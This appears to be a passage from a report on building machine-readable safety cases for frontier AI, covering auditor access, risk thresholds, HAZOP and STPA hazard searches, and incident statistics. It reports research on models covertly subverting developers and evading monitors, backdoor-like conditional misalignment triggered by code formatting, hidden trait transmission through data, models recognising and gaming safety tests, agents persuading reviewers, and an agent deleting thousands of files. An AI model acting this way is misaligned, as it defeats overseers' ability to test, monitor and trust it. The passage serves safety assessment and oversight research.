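Even an auditor's report may leave basic facts unverified. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) notes that an outsider can't confirm that the tested system is the one people are using, or that the published transcripts are complete. Tang compares this situation with that of operating systems whose makers let others rebuild each component and check its hash against the official one. Comparing hashes would help only someone who has the model file, as with the hashes in Zhao's records.

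OpenAI's pilot programme gives outside assessors better but still limited access. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, although he welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors.

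Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

These four claims would fit easily into a machine-readable safety case, which would show how much the third depends on the fourth. Suppose the logs show no attempts. If monitoring catches half of all attempts, there is only a 3% chance that five attempts would all go unnoticed, so a clean log is good evidence that there were few or none. If it catches one in ten, there is about a 5% chance that even 28 attempts would all go unnoticed. Both figures assume that each attempt is detected or missed independently of the others, which is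 doubtful for a model that has found a blind spot. A tree diagram would place the four claims side by side, but the file should also link the third to the fourth, so that doubt about monitoring also applies to the claim about internal use.

Apollo's terms also show what a record of confidential evidence might need. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

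An evidence record could have a field that marks the evidence as public, seen by the auditor, attested by the developer, or withheld. A query could then find every claim that rests only on the developer's word. This works even if the published version of a frontier safety case omits the secret information.

Independence is harder to record in a field. A program can check that the name under "auditor" differs from the developer's, but all four of OpenAI's assessors would pass that check, even though their arrangements with OpenAI differ. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, while Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned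 it down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired. A schema could record who pays the auditor, who chose the subject and who can stop publication, so that readers can judge the auditor's independence for themselves.

The same applies to the person who writes OpenAI's dissent report. Someone from another team has less reason to defend the training run than its leaders do, but still works for the company that wants the model.

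### How much risk is acceptable

Two auditors could agree on every hazard, safeguard and test result and still disagree about whether a model is safe enough. Suppose both estimate that the model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 deaths. The model fails under the limit of one in ten million that Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketched, but passes under a limit of one in 100,000. Somebody has to choose the limit before software can compare the estimate with it.

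Developers have mostly published thresholds of severity. OpenAI's framework refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill for Congress would use the same damage figure, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Counting serious injuries could matter a good deal, since an attack might injure hundreds of people and kill ten. None of these thresholds includes a probability. OpenAI promises to keep risks within acceptable levels, considering both the scale and probability of harm, but it doesn't give a number.

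British safety law often requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" instead of setting a fixed numerical limit. Companies can stop when the cost of a further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest this principle for frontier models, partly because multiplying any small probability by the harm of human extinction seems to give an infinite risk. The principle doesn't fully solve that problem, because if the harm really counts as infinite, no cost is disproportionate to reducing it. The principle works better for H1, where the company can compare the cost of more backups with the cost of lost records.

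In safety engineering, a named "risk owner" accepts the remaining risk. A safety case file could include that person's name and the date they accepted it. This would at least make clear whose judgement it was, though the people exposed to the risk may never have had a say.

### Government-set hazard levels

If every developer sets its own levels, outsiders can't easily compare them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) found that organisations had taken different and sometimes incompatible approaches to risk tiers. It wanted a more standard approach that still left room for innovation.

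*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, would have the government set the levels. Within six months, the standards agency NIST would publish the levels and the safeguards each one requires, working with national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be tested by the agencies against real incidents. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

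This would help with two of the five questions. A shared scale would give every developer's records a field with the same permitted values, and required safeguards for each level would create the links that OpenAI's framework lacks. Permanent examiners would also have better access than an assessor on a four-month project.

The comparison with nuclear safety is weaker. The US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure. AI models have no similar quantity, so a model's level would depend on tests that may underestimate it. A single level would also describe the model's capabilities more than its hazards, since two models at the same level could differ completely in what they do to a customer's files.

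Six months also seems optimistic. NIST's project to adapt its security controls to AI was still at the outline stage in October 2026. The agencies could start with a rough scale and revise it, provided each record stated which version it used.

### Would a fixed schema encourage box-ticking?

Feakins and colleagues share the old worry that safety cases turn into paperwork. They also criticise a suggestion that frontier safety arguments should become fixed standards, because a safety case should be able to change with the system and its setting. A required schema could easily push developers towards paperwork, since an engineer with a release deadline will fill in every required field just to complete the form.

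Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, has almost the opposite worry. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and that no clear standard exists for what it should contain. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy commercial pressure. Companies might carry on dangerously with a "stamp of approval", and regulators might treat some more leniently than others.

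A schema would help with the last of these problems. If two companies submit comparable records and only one gets approval, the difference in treatment is easier to see than it would be with two long essays. A schema wouldn't supply the missing science, and it could make the approval look more official. A regulator should therefore never treat a file that passes every query as proof that the system is safe, and it might be better to publish the list of failed queries without an overall score.

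The risk of box-ticking has to be weighed against the risk that developers will leave things out when they can write whatever they like. Staufer and colleagues scored evaluation reports that followed no common schema and, on average, disclosed very little about access and integrity. Those reports are no longer recent, but the table above suggests that little traceable evidence is public even now. For now, omission looks like the bigger problem, and a required field makes an omission visible.

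Much depends on which fields the schema requires. Every developer will answer "yes" to a field for "appropriate safeguards". Fields for exact versions, dates, numbers of tests, open objections and the names of people who approved a decision are harder to fill in without making a claim that could turn out to be false. The argument itself can stay in prose, so a developer can explain why an unusual system needs an unusual safety case. The schema should allow "unknown" and "withheld" as values, because without them people may make up answers.

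The auditors then need time to open some of the records that passed. The coding agent's refusal test would be a good place to start, since its record had every field filled in but its prompts asked for hate speech.

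## Can a list of hazards be shown to be complete?

If a hazard in a company's file has no claim, the company can write the missing argument or delete the hazard. Either change lets the file pass, because software can check only the hazards listed in the file.

The coding agent's safety case addresses each hazard in turn. Even if the company shows beyond doubt that it has controlled H1 (unrequested data changes), H2 (help with malware) and H3 (leaked passwords), the claim "The agent is acceptably safe" follows only if no other hazards matter. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests writing such premises into the safety case as "completeness claims". Reviewers can then challenge them, but the company still needs evidence for them.

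The length of a hazard list is weak evidence that it is complete. The company could import all 1,725 risks in MIT's repository and still miss one that depends on how its own servers work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier warning that taxonomies may give a misleading sense of completeness. A record of how the company searched for hazards would be better evidence. Safety engineers have methods for identifying hazards from a description of the system, so a reviewer can examine the search as well as its results.

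### HAZOP and STPA

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1970s. A team divides a system into parts, lists the attributes of each part, and combines every attribute with guide words such as "no", "more" and "part of". In a chemical plant, "no flow" might suggest a blocked pipe and "more pressure" a burst tank. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that each combination describes a deviation from what the designers intended.

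Suppose an engineer asks the coding agent to move supplier records from one internal database to another and then delete the originals. The team goes through the guide words:

| Guide word | Deviation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| More | The agent copies some records twice, so the company pays some suppliers twice | not on the list |
| Part of | It copies the names but not the bank details | not on the list |
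| As well as | It also "tidies up" a neighbouring folder | H1 |
| Early | It deletes the originals before it has copied them all | not on the list |

Three of the four deviations fall outside H1 because the engineer asked the agent to change these records. Those three don't involve malware or passwords either. The company therefore needs a new entry, H4, for requested changes that leave data incomplete or wrong. The company's permissions do little to protect against H4, since the agent needs write access to do the job.

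HAZOP results are questionable when the boundary of the study is vast or ill-defined, and they depend greatly on who takes part, according to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016). The number of deviations to discuss also grows quickly, reaching 1,500 for thirty tasks with five attributes each and ten guide words. And HAZOP covers only departures from the design, although a system can cause harm while working as intended.

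Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) addresses that last problem. Its handbook was co-written by Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
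3. For each command, or "control action", ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

In the third stage, the analyst considers four possibilities for every control action. Here they are for an engineer's confirmation of the agent's commands:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody provides it | The engineer goes home with half of the commands unconfirmed, so half of the records never move | H4 |
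| Providing it causes a hazard | The engineer confirms a command that empties the wrong folder | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The engineer confirms the deletion of the originals before the agent has copied them | H4 |
| Wrong duration | An approval meant for one clean-up stays valid all week | H1 |

STPA also yields H4 and shows, unlike the HAZOP table, that human confirmation, which the company introduced as a safeguard against H1, can cause H4.

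Software can check that the company has recorded an answer for each of the four possibilities. A control structure with 12 control actions should have 48 answers, even if some are "not applicable", and a SHACL shape could report any that are missing. But nobody will consider a control action that isn't in the diagram. If the company forgot the scheduled job that restarts the agent every night, all 48 answers could be present and correct without covering it. STPA therefore doesn't prove that a list is complete, but it turns the question into whether the diagram matches the real system, which an outsider can investigate.

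### What STPA found at AI companies

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's secrets. Mylius found causes that were not explicit in the sketch. For instance, staff might delay a shutdown because of pressure to finish important research, or the security team might lack the authority to insist on one. The agent might also persuade a human reviewer to approve its work.

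These additions are plausible and useful, but they aren't strong evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The work required seems manageable. In a pilot at Google that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

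In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent at a generic frontier AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They rejected HAZOP because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear purpose, whereas an agent may work against its overseers. They used STPA with two related methods, one for finding responsibilities missing from an organisation's published plans and the other for finding ways that ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard.

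- In the published plans, they found somebody with the authority to expand an agent's deployment, but nobody with the authority to cut it back. Such a person may exist inside the companies.
- With STPA, they found that a command to stop the agent could come too late, either because the decision takes too long or because the warning sits in a queue.
- From ordinary variation, they derived four patterns. In one, reviewers read the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code itself, and then mostly confirm that the code does what the explanation promised.

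The last pattern matters for the company's safety case because the agent's own account of a command could mislead reviewers even if they read every command. Giving them more time to read wouldn't necessarily help.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) singles out wrong timing and wrong duration as especially hard to overcome, because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them. The agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files took 103 seconds, so an engineer who needed two minutes to notice would have been too late to stop it.

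Carlucci and colleagues call their findings candidates because they had no operational data to confirm that any of them happen in practice. They also expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw a different control structure and find different hazards, so a company can't treat one team's STPA as the definitive list.

### How carmakers treat unknown hazards

An emergency braking system can miss a pedestrian in low sun even though no part of it has broken. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards of this kind. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

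| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Area 3 is the completeness problem. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the standard requires a manufacturer to test the vehicle well enough to reduce the probability of such scenarios to an acceptable level. The manufacturer does not have to show that area 3 is empty.

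That level can be a rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes an example from the standard in which the limit is a number of collisions per distance driven. For a known trigger, engineers can split the rate in two:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the trigger × chance of the behaviour when the trigger occurs

If the coding agent meets a Windows junction 20 times a week and follows it into the wrong folder one time in 200, the company should expect a wrong deletion about every ten weeks.

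Engineers must also consider whether the trigger tends to occur where it does the most damage. Suppose 1% of the agent's tasks involve a junction and 5% involve backup folders. If the two are independent, 0.05% of tasks involve both. If the company uses junctions only in its backup folders, 1% do, 20 times as many.

This arithmetic doesn't work for triggers that nobody has identified. For those, the manufacturer has to drive many kilometres in ordinary traffic and see what happens. The equivalent for the agent is a large sample of real work, like the 600 test episodes but with a realistic mix of tasks. This is easier for carmakers because roads change much more slowly than AI models.

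### The Good-Turing estimate

A company that sorts its incidents into categories can estimate how often it will meet a new one. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, needs only two numbers. N is the number of incidents so far, and f₁ is the number of categories that contain exactly one incident:

chance that the next incident belongs to an unseen category ≈ f₁ / N

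This is because f₁ of the N incidents in the log are the only ones in their category. Each of them would have been in a new category if it had been logged after all the others. If the next incident is like the earlier ones, the chance that its category is new is therefore about f₁/N.

Suppose a company has logged 400 incidents, and 12 categories have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next incident will belong to an unseen category is 12/400, or 3%. If that is right, there is a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) that at least one of the next 50 incidents will belong to a category the company has never seen. The estimate doesn't measure damage, and the unseen categories could include the most harmful incidents.

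*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from situations a system's developers have never seen to those they have seen too rarely. In a sample of 275 hospital admissions, sorted by main diagnosis, about 95% belonged to categories with fewer than five admissions. The calculation uses the observed frequencies, so it gives no weight to diagnoses that never appeared in the sample. The paper also proposes weighting each situation by its consequences, which would help with rare but severe incidents.

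The result depends heavily on how fine the categories are. Pal and colleagues split 14 physical activities, recorded by wearable sensors, into 78 combinations of activity, sensor angle and intensity. The share of poorly covered situations rose, although the recordings were the same.

Merging categories has the opposite effect. Suppose a manager at the company combines the 12 single-incident categories into six pairs. "Emptied a folder through a junction" and "emptied a folder through a network shortcut", for example, become "emptied the wrong folder". Every category now contains at least two incidents:

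| | Incidents | Categories with one incident | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| After merging | 400 | 0 | 0% |

Merging observed categories leaves the agent as dangerous as before and can never raise f₁, so a company that wants a low estimate has a reason to merge them. A regulator who asks for the estimate should therefore also ask for the categories, fix them before counting begins, and compare the results at two or three levels of detail. Broad public taxonomies would be of little use for this. If annotators must place every incident in one of MIT's 24 subdomains, they will soon have used nearly all of them, and they will record new kinds of failure under "lack of capability or robustness".

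The estimate also assumes that incidents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but AI incidents violate this assumption. A single bug can hit 30 users in a week, which makes the log look more repetitive than the underlying hazards are. If the company gives its agent the ability to send email, the agent can cause incidents that were previously impossible, and 400 incidents logged before the change provide no information about how often the new ones will occur. Failures that nobody notices or reports add nothing to f₁, however common they are.

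So a high figure is a good reason to distrust a hazard list, but a low one is only weak reassurance.

### Where the system ends

Every method so far needs a description of the system and its operating conditions. Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, argued in November 2026 that the difficulties with advanced AI begin with this requirement. He thinks it is unclear how to apply safety engineers' methods to such systems, or whether they work, because anyone who tries immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. He identifies these as the problems of agent foundations, the study of what an agent is and how goal-directed systems behave.

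The boundary of a system usually encloses the parts that its designer controls. According to Long, a boundary that is too small leaves some of the risks that the designer is responsible for out of the safety argument, while one that is too large makes the designer answer for risks that nobody in the company can control.

Even the coding agent raises this problem if it leaves notes in a file for its next session. If the company treats that file as part of the environment, its engineers may never ask what happens when the notes are wrong. If they instead define the system as everything that can influence the agent, they have to include every web page it reads.

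It may not even be clear what "the agent" refers to. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether it means the model's weights, one running copy, or a group of copies that communicate through shared infrastructure. The question arose from an incident at OpenAI in which models in supposedly separate test runs shared their discoveries. The answer affects the hazard list because an STPA diagram with a single box for "the agent" has no arrow between copies, so an analysis based on it can't identify a hazard in which one copy passes a stolen password to another.

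Operating conditions are also hard to fix in advance. A carmaker can restrict a driving function to motorways in dry weather, and the car doesn't alter the roads it drives on. The coding agent can change its own operating conditions by installing tools, writing scripts and editing code that it will work in later. The company can still limit these changes through permissions and network settings, but the developer of a general-purpose model has far less control over the conditions in which it operates.

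Long argues persuasively that the description is hard to write, but doesn't show that hazard analysis is useless without one that everybody accepts. Carlucci and colleagues simply took the AI company as their system and got useful findings from STPA with little adaptation. They did have to change another of their methods, because it assumes that technology behaves much more consistently than people do, which isn't true of AI agents.

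Ziosi and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis from a review of the whole risk management process. Three of the open problems they list bear on completeness:

- How can anyone draw a consistent boundary around a frontier model that other companies modify, reuse and build into their products?
- How can developers find risks that come from complex interactions, or that nobody knows about yet?
- How can they identify events without precedent, when the incident databases mostly reflect what attracted public attention?

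The paper classifies all three as conflicts with established risk management, so developers can't solve them just by following existing standards more carefully. It treats two other gaps as failures to apply what is already known. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Developers' safety frameworks also focus more on a model's capabilities than on the tools and access it gets in use, which is one reason they miss hazards like H1.

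### Judging a search adequate

Safety engineers can reply that nobody has ever proved a hazard list complete, for a reactor or a railway. A regulator can reasonably ask whether the developer searched well enough, given what could go wrong.

Lee and colleagues assume that developers can't list every hazard of an AI system in advance, because some appear only in tests that resemble real use. They recommend limited claims instead, such as "version 2.1 is acceptably safe for these 30 kinds of task, with these permissions". The evidence should be recent and repeatable, and include records of how the developer responded to hazards it discovered.

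The completeness claim can be limited too. In place of "the list contains every hazard", the company might write:

> Two teams, one from outside the company, searched version 2.1 for hazards in November 2026. They applied HAZOP to 30 kinds of task and STPA to 12 control actions. They found no new high-severity hazards in their last two meetings.

This could be false in ways an auditor can discover. For example, the control structure may leave out the nightly restart, or the outside team may have spent only an afternoon on the job. Ziosi and colleagues propose that the hazard list record its scope, its assumptions, the methods used and every later change. Software could then flag a search that predates the current version of the agent. A person would still have to check whether the teams included anyone who understands the company's backups.

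Disagreement between analysts can help estimate how many hazards they have all missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, its 15 are half the total, so there are about 30. The two teams together have found 25, so about five are still missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking some fish and counting how many they catch again. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the number missing is probably higher than five.

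How good a search has to be depends on the stakes. At the company, the worst plausible result of missing a hazard may be losing a month of records, so a careful search by two teams seems adequate. Barrett and colleagues found that it is easier to list the ways a scheming coding agent could cause harm than the ways a future superintelligence could. With a superintelligence, a single missed hazard could kill everyone, and the engineers would have no earlier incidents to learn from and could not be confident that their diagram was right.

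## What happens when a failure fits no existing category?

Even a careful search misses some hazards, and a company usually learns about those from a failure, its own or somebody else's. Somebody then has to enter the failure in the hazard file. If it doesn't fit, there are three possible explanations:

- The schema lacks a word, so no category or field describes what went wrong.
- The schema lacks a relation, so it can describe each part of the failure but can't connect them.
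- The schema has both, and nobody used them.

Editing the schema helps only with the first two. Research and incidents from 2025 and 2026 include four kinds of failure that together give examples of all three: a single cause with effects in many categories, a hazard that arises from the interaction of components that each work, a test result that no longer means what it used to, and an event whose familiar label hides what is important about it.

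### One cause, many categories

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators and recommending crimes. This effect is called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

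*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme.

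Suppose the supplier of the company's coding agent made this mistake with a batch of bad code. Users might report that the agent gave dangerous health advice, offered tips on fraud and said it wanted to rule the world. MIT's taxonomy would put these reports in different subdomains, and the AI Incident Database couldn't group them as variants of one incident, because variants must have similar harms. Each report would therefore look like a small, separate problem.

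AIRO, the ontology in which the company writes its hazard records, allows one risk source to be linked to any number of risks. An engineer could link "insecure code in the training data" to all of these harms in a few minutes. But before the 2025 experiments, they had little reason to connect insecure code with health advice.

The schema also had no term for what connects the training task to its effect. Wang and colleagues point out that people describe the task as "producing insecure code" and the effect as something like "being generally evil", which are different concepts. To find the connection, they compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that splits this activity into about two million features. They found ten features that most strongly controlled the misalignment. They named the strongest "toxic persona" because it responds to quotes from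 morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Under this explanation, training on bad answers strengthens a type of character that would give them, and the model then answers questions on other topics as that character too. A hazard list arranged by topic has no entry for a character. Nadaf found a similar structure in a smaller open model before any fine-tuning. Removing it from the model's internal activity throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

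The explanation isn't settled. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises existing accounts for relying on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals, and questions whether the spread is "emergent" relative to the base model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds, the model may already have treated topics as related that people put in separate categories.

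The company's existing checks would help a little. Fine-tuning produces a new version of the model, so if the supplier announced the change, the query for evidence from older versions would flag every test. The engineers would then repeat the deletion and refusal tests, but they wouldn't test health advice, because it isn't on a coding agent's hazard list.

Even the right questions can give a misleadingly good result. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. They then asked the models the usual questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

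| Model | Misaligned answers, normal format (any mixture up to 90% insecure code) | Misaligned answers, Python format (20% insecure code) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |

A coding agent's ordinary work involves code, so it could easily resemble the trigger. Later training on good examples doesn't reliably remove the problem. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment on their test questions with about 120 examples of secure code, but Dubiński and colleagues could still bring out misalignment with code-like prompts after training on 10,000 examples of harmless chat.

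*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a case where the ontology would lack a relation. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. In a record of that dataset, the entry "harmful content: none" would look correct. To spot the hazard, a program would need a link from the dataset to the model that generated it.

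### Hazards between components

A safety case may argue that a system is safe because each of its parts is. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested this argument in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), using teams made up of copies of a single model that its developer had already trained to behave well.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because the test data had 28 cases among 100 patients and the budget paid for treating only 14.

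The researchers compared one agent that did the whole job with a team of nine. The team's project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each coder. A second task, with the same kind of conflict, was to build a news recommender that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's.

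| Anthropic model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

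The scores need careful interpretation. Because the two goals conflict, a less safe sepsis program is also cheaper, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's compromise as the right one. That is a value judgement, though it seems reasonable when a missed case is fatal. They also tested only Anthropic's models.

The likely mechanism is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. A language model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, discovered that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. All three behaviours were less common in teams of Mythos Preview agents than in single agents. Across all models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for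 the three behaviours. The evidence from the recommender was weaker, because the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Reviewing each module didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of overall safety, with authority to change any module, and to give the team a written safety specification. This suggests the missing relation was between a hazard and whoever is responsible for it across the whole system.

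The coding agent's file has no such relation. Suppose the company uses two instances of the agent to move supplier records, one to copy them and the other to delete the originals. Each passes its tests and does what an engineer asked. If the second starts before the first has finished, the company loses data. The file links each claim to safeguards and evidence, but it doesn't record that one instance must wait for the other.

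*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving everybody with teams of agents that each served a different person, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a limited overnight computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, against 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for one of OpenAI's models.

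A record can also be accurate and still miss the failure. In another setting, personal assistants placed a shared order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed orders and bookings, but the message had entered that agent's context, the text it was working from, in only 47% to 67% of them. When it had, the group kept to the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't. A "request sent" field in a schema would be marked yes for nearly all of these orders and bookings, including many where the request had not entered the agent's context.

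At a simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another successfully booked 69.5% of urgent patients, compared with 81.0% for teams that couldn't. All the agents could read shared patient notes. More communication isn't always better, so the company can't simply list "agents can message each other" as a safeguard.

Even very good statistics about individual agents can fail to reveal a hazard of this kind. For example, two agents might each use the backup server on half of all days. They would overload it on half of all days if they always used it together, but never if they took turns. Testing each agent separately would give 50% in both cases. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a real example with groups of nine agents. The instructions gave all nine agents the same number in some groups and gave each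 agent a different number in others. For two of the models tested, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate under both arrangements, but the groups' results differed markedly.

Terms for such failures already existed. MIT's taxonomy has a subdomain for multi-agent risks, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 taxonomy that divides these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. An engineer could have added "multi-agent risk" to the hazard list, but would still have needed relations to record the order of tasks, whether messages were received and who was responsible for the result.

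### When a test result changes its meaning

Tests are less convincing if a model can recognise them, and models increasingly can. Vincent Chow reported in the South China Morning Post in June 2026 that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months (*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*).

Anthropic measures this by examining a model's internal activity during simulated conversations. In November 2026 a contributor to the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collected the company's figures for the share of transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and let this "shape a substantive choice":

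| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic says little about which way those choices changed or by how much. That is a serious gap for a safety case, because a model that behaves better when it notices a test makes the results too optimistic, while one that treats the scenario as harmless fiction could make them too pessimistic.

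In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and telling a model about a test isn't the same as letting it find out. Still, an auditor who had seen only the 7% result would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated on this task without the line.

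Other studies find weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness the researchers measured.

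The measurements also have problems. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows that model rankings can change depending on which model produced the examples of ordinary use. Prompts that detect awareness well in one model can also do little better than guessing in another.

The confirmation measure from *Assurance 2.0* shows how much this can matter. In the earlier example, a good score on the malware refusal test had a probability of 0.9 for a reliable model and 0.1 for an unreliable one, a ratio of 9. Now suppose that an unreliable model has a 50% chance of recognising the test, and that it then does as well as a reliable one. Its chance of a good score becomes:

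0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The result was strong evidence and is now weak evidence, although the score, date and version in the record are the same. If the model always recognised the test, the ratio would be 1 and the result would be no evidence. The 600 clean deletion episodes have the same weakness, and running more of them wouldn't help.

The existing queries can't detect this change. They would only prompt the company to rerun the refusal test on each new model, and if newer models are better at recognising tests, the score might even improve.

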